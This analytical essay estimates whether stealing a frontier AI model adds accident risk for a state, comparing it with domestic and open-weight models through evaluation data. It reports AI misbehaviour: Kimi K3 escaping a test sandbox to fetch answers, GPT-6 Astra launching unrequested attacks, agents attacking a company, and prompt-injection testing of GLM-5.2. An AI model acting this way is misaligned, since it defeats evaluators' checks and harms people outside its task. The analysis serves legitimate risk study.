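If the stolen model in the air-defense post shot down an airliner, investigators would look for the fault in the model. To find out how much the theft contributed, they would also need to know what would have happened without it. The state would probably still have used some kind of AI in the post, perhaps a weaker model from one of its own companies. That model might have shot down the same airliner, or the state might never have used it for that task.

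### Added risk

Added risk is the accident risk when a state uses a stolen model minus the risk if it had used its own or openly available models. The comparison holds everything but the theft constant, including the state's enemies, officers and deadlines. Added risk can be negative, because a stolen model might prevent more accidents than it causes.

In either world, the risk over a given period is roughly

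risk = N × f × h,

where N is the number of tasks the state gives the model, f is the chance that a task ends in failure, and h is the average harm per failure.

Suppose the state gives its own model 1,000 tasks and the model fails 2 percent of them, or 20. The stolen model fails only 0.5 percent of the time, but because it is so good, the state gives it 10,000 tasks, and it fails 50. If each failure does the same harm, the theft has done more harm, through 30 extra failures, even though the stolen model is four times as reliable. The number of failures would be equal at 4,000 tasks. Theft therefore adds risk when the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

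Harm per failure can change the result just as much. If the state also moves the stolen model from paperwork to weapons, and the model's failures become five times as harmful on average, the break-even point drops to 800 tasks, which is fewer than the state gave its own model.

The example leaves out what happens to the other 9,000 tasks if there is no theft. If they are attacks that the state would not have attempted without the stolen model, they don't take place. But if they are intelligence summaries, people still have to write them, and people make mistakes too. Suppose they fail 1 percent of the time.

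| Without the theft, the state | Failures without theft | Failures with theft | Added failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its own model 1,000 tasks and drops the other 9,000 | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Gives its own model 1,000 tasks and has people do the rest | 110 | 50 | −60 |
| Gives its own model all 10,000 tasks | 200 | 50 | −150 |

Stealing the same model can thus add accidents or prevent them. All these rates are invented, and the rest of the argument is about which row is closest to what a real state would do.

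### How far behind the alternatives are

If a state didn't steal a model, its alternative would depend on whether it has strong AI companies. China has several companies near the frontier, and its security apparatus already uses DeepSeek's models. A state without such companies would probably download models that others publish.

The evidence that China's military prefers domestic models is indirect. The PLA unit that wanted help with sensitive source code considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting the core technology of AI agents that serve national defense, which suggests that it has such agents or expects to have them soon. If the preference is strong, a stolen American model would have to displace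 systems that the military has already approved and can ask a supplier to repair.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that a new open model matches, then counting the months between their releases. The main estimates come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports another estimate, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government.

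| What the researchers compared | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| Overall ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 against the US frontier (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
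| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

Epoch AI equates the average four-month gap in overall ability with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a larger gap than four months may suggest. The real lag may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

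These figures may be too low for some thieves and too high for others. They start from the day a developer releases a model, so the lag could be longer if a thief takes a model that the developer has not released, or never will. But they describe models that anyone can download, and China's military might get better ones directly from Chinese companies, so its lag could be shorter than the table suggests.

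### Would a stronger model get more work?

The Pentagon's rapid rollout of AI tools shows that a military may hand out a model widely. But a thief, unlike the Pentagon, could not advertise its tools, and it would need enough computers to run a very large model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' prices, which are only a rough guide to the computing involved, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack. Still, a state short of chips might be able to give many more tasks to a domestic model that needs less computing than to a stolen one. The 1,000 and 10,000 in the example would then have to be swapped.

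Open models also already do some of the work a state might want a stolen model for. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. In November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that security researchers at CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Hackers would therefore still use AI for a substantial number of tasks even if no model were stolen.

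A stolen model would make the most difference on tasks that the alternatives cannot finish. Just before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

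The gap was wider in another test, where models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks. The best American models gained full control of the browser in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. An officer would be unlikely to order operations with an agent that succeeds once in ten tries, but might order many with one that succeeds more than half the time. The institutes call the results preliminary, and their simulated company had no defenders to stop an intruder.

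The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest tasks. If so, copying a model's answers passes on its ordinary skills more easily than its rarest ones, whereas stolen weights would contain both. But people disagree about how much Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, owes to distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

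### Would it make fewer mistakes?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a direct comparison between GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested Mythos Preview without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, which a thief wouldn't have either. The last column shows how many times as often GLM-5.2 failed as Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of failures |
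|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 2.9 |
| Turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% | 1.8 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 1.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.2 |

The stronger model failed less often on all of these tests, but never by the factor of four in the example. On the science questions, the difference was within the margin of error. If failures on military tasks fell by a factor of 2.9, the state in the example would break even at 2,900 tasks instead of 4,000. With a factor of 1.2, it would break even at 1,200. Theft might therefore improve the quality of software a good deal but make little difference to the accuracy of an intelligence summary. None of these tests involves radar tracks or intercepted messages, where the state's own model might do better than the stolen one because it was trained on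 the state's own data.

A failed test is also different from an accident. An agent that gets stuck at step 17 of an attack has failed its task, but it has usually done less damage than one that finished. If both agents entered a hospital's network by mistake, the stronger one would be more likely to get into its servers. In offensive hacking, then, a better model may have a lower f for its assigned task and a higher h when it goes out of bounds.

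The stolen model may also exceed its instructions more often than the state's own. In the British institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the state's own model behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol and the stolen one like GPT-6 Astra, the stolen model would add risk even if it were given the same number of tasks. Nobody has published a comparable rate for Chinese models. Two models from one company are also weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI or another developer may well correct the problem.

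### Kimi K3 and the open connection

The best-known incident with a Chinese model took place in the summer of 2026. Frontier Security, an American company, was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills in a sandbox that it had built with software from the British government's AI Security Institute, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). A configuration mistake left the sandbox's outgoing internet connection open. Kimi K3 found the open connection, downloaded the test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and used them. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described this as an escape from a British government testing environment, but the British government did not run the test.

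Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* quotes Paul Kassianik, a researcher at Frontier, as saying that Kimi K3 was good at pursuing a goal "by any means necessary". Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped their tests that summer, it attacked nobody. But Frontier considered its case more serious because anyone could download Kimi K3 as it was, whereas the American models were unreleased or running with reduced safeguards.

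Frontier's argument is about danger to the public, and it is weaker when the same state holds both models being compared. A stolen American model would also lack its safeguards, and the state could remove either model's refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term for removing refusals.

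The incident also cannot show that Kimi K3 is more restrained than the American models. The answers were on a public website, so it didn't need to break into anything. OpenAI's agents attacked a company after many of them had spent a long time on tasks with no solution. Comparing the models' restraint would require giving Kimi K3 the same impossible tasks, open connection and amount of time.

### Missing documents and a hostile victim

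A thief has no developer to ask, which should make a stolen model fail more often than a domestic one, but how much more depends on what the domestic developer knows. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards, or resistance to attackers who try to take over the model. Z.ai also claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On its own unpublished test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. An army that believed Z.ai's claim could easily give its domestic model work it was not ready for.

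Outsiders supply some of the missing knowledge about open models. CAISI's public 21-page assessment describes GLM-5.2's weaknesses, and China's military can read it. Someone who steals an unreleased model gets no such information unless they also steal the developer's test records.

The victim of a theft can search its own identical copy of the model for flaws. This seems to be a serious disadvantage of a stolen model, but open models share it because a rival can download them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it for flaws. It hid instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents and checked whether the model, working as an office assistant, would obey them. It also used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open models, but not for as long as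 the American closed models.

CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards their customers get, so a stolen copy without them might do worse. But if most of the resistance to manipulation comes from training, a stolen copy would still have it, and could be harder to manipulate than the open model it replaces. Of the thief's own models, only one whose weights the state keeps secret, such as one built for its military, would clearly be harder to manipulate than a stolen one.

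In the example, with 1,000 tasks in both worlds, the stolen model would fail five times and the state's own model 20 times. Missing documents and a hostile victim would together have to quadruple the stolen model's failure rate to erase its advantage. That seems unlikely at the intelligence desk, where an analyst can notice and correct a recurring mistake, but quite possible in an air-defense post during a war with the victim, who could use a single flaw in the model against every battery at once.

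### A difference of a few months

If the state's own models reach the stolen model's level a few months later, the state will give them the same tasks anyway. On this view, theft makes accidents happen sooner but adds few in the long run. Suppose the state repeats the tasks in the example every month, so the theft adds 30 failures a month. If the state's own models catch up after six months, the theft will have added 180 failures, or 360 if catching up takes a year.

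Over a longer period, the theft could even prevent more failures than it caused. Suppose that the domestic model catches up in ability but fails 1 percent of its 10,000 tasks each month. It would have 100 failures a month, while the stolen model would still have 50. After about another three and a half months, the theft would have prevented as many failures as it had caused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind on ability but much further behind on safety, which gives this scenario some support. However, part of that difference comes from safeguards on the developer's servers, which a thief would not get.

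The months in between still matter. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Theft shortens that time. A stolen agent that strayed into a hospital's network in March might find a weakness that the hospital would have fixed by September, so the average failure would do more harm at the start.

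The lag may also grow for states that depend on other countries' open models. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese companies became more cautious about what they released. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it had checked the model for security risks and warned organizations of weaknesses in their systems.

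The companies were responding partly to their own government. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce announced a draft list of 40 technologies that would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had to start registering any export of these technologies immediately, before the list became final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that 23 of the items concern AI. The rules would restrict exports of the core technology of models that are trained on data that could affect national security and that either have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The restrictions may be loose for open models, since the government promised easier procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic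 licenses.

Such rules would barely affect China's own military, which is not an export customer. But for a country that relies on downloading Chinese models, the best lawful alternative to theft could stop improving or lose the hacking abilities the country wanted. A stolen model would then make a bigger difference, because the alternative would be weaker. Limiting hacking ability would also give only partial protection. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing hacking material from training a good compromise but not a perfect one.

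### When theft would add the most, and when it would prevent accidents

The case that theft adds a lot of risk is strongest for a state without leading AI companies that wants the model for hacking. The models it could get lawfully would complete few of its planned attacks, so most operations with the stolen model would be new ones. Because these would not replace work by people, there would be no avoided human mistakes to offset the model's. The agent would also be capable enough to do damage in any network it strayed into, and the owners would not yet have had time to prepare. This corresponds to the first row of the earlier table, but with much more harm per failure.

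China is the best example of a state where theft might change little. Its military already has domestic models and seems to prefer them. A stolen model's lead of a few months would be hard to use, because approving a new system and connecting it to secret networks can take that long. Suspicion of planted faults would give its officers another reason to wait. If the military was going to use AI agents against foreign ministries anyway, most of the dangers described earlier would exist without any theft.

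Stealing a model could make accidents rarer if the government that steals it has already decided to put AI everywhere. Such a government would give its own model all 10,000 tasks, whether or not the model was ready, as an army might if it believed its supplier's claims. Replacing that model with a more reliable stolen one would prevent mistakes and change nothing else. This is most plausible for translation, summaries and software for the state's own use, where the failures are ordinary errors and it hardly matters whether the model stays within bounds. It is least plausible for autonomous hacking, where that matters most.

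Of these, the argument about a state without its own leading companies seems the best supported, because the gap between open and closed models is widest on difficult attacks and because Chinese companies have begun to restrict what they publish. It still depends on the untested assumption that officers would order many more operations if they had a better agent.

Some of the facts needed to answer this question could be obtained. AISI could run its simulated exercise on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 with the same written limits it gave GPT-6 Astra, and publish how often each model broke them. Those results would replace the invented failure rates for at least one of the three posts. It would also help to know how often human analysts make mistakes in the work a model would take over, since the choice between the first two rows of the table depends on that rate. Armed forces could measure it on old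 cases at any time.

The lag behind unreleased models is harder to establish, because developers and Chinese companies would both have to disclose how long they keep a model before releasing it. The hardest number to get is how much work officers would give a stolen model, which depends partly on whether they know where it came from. The thief may have decided not to tell them.
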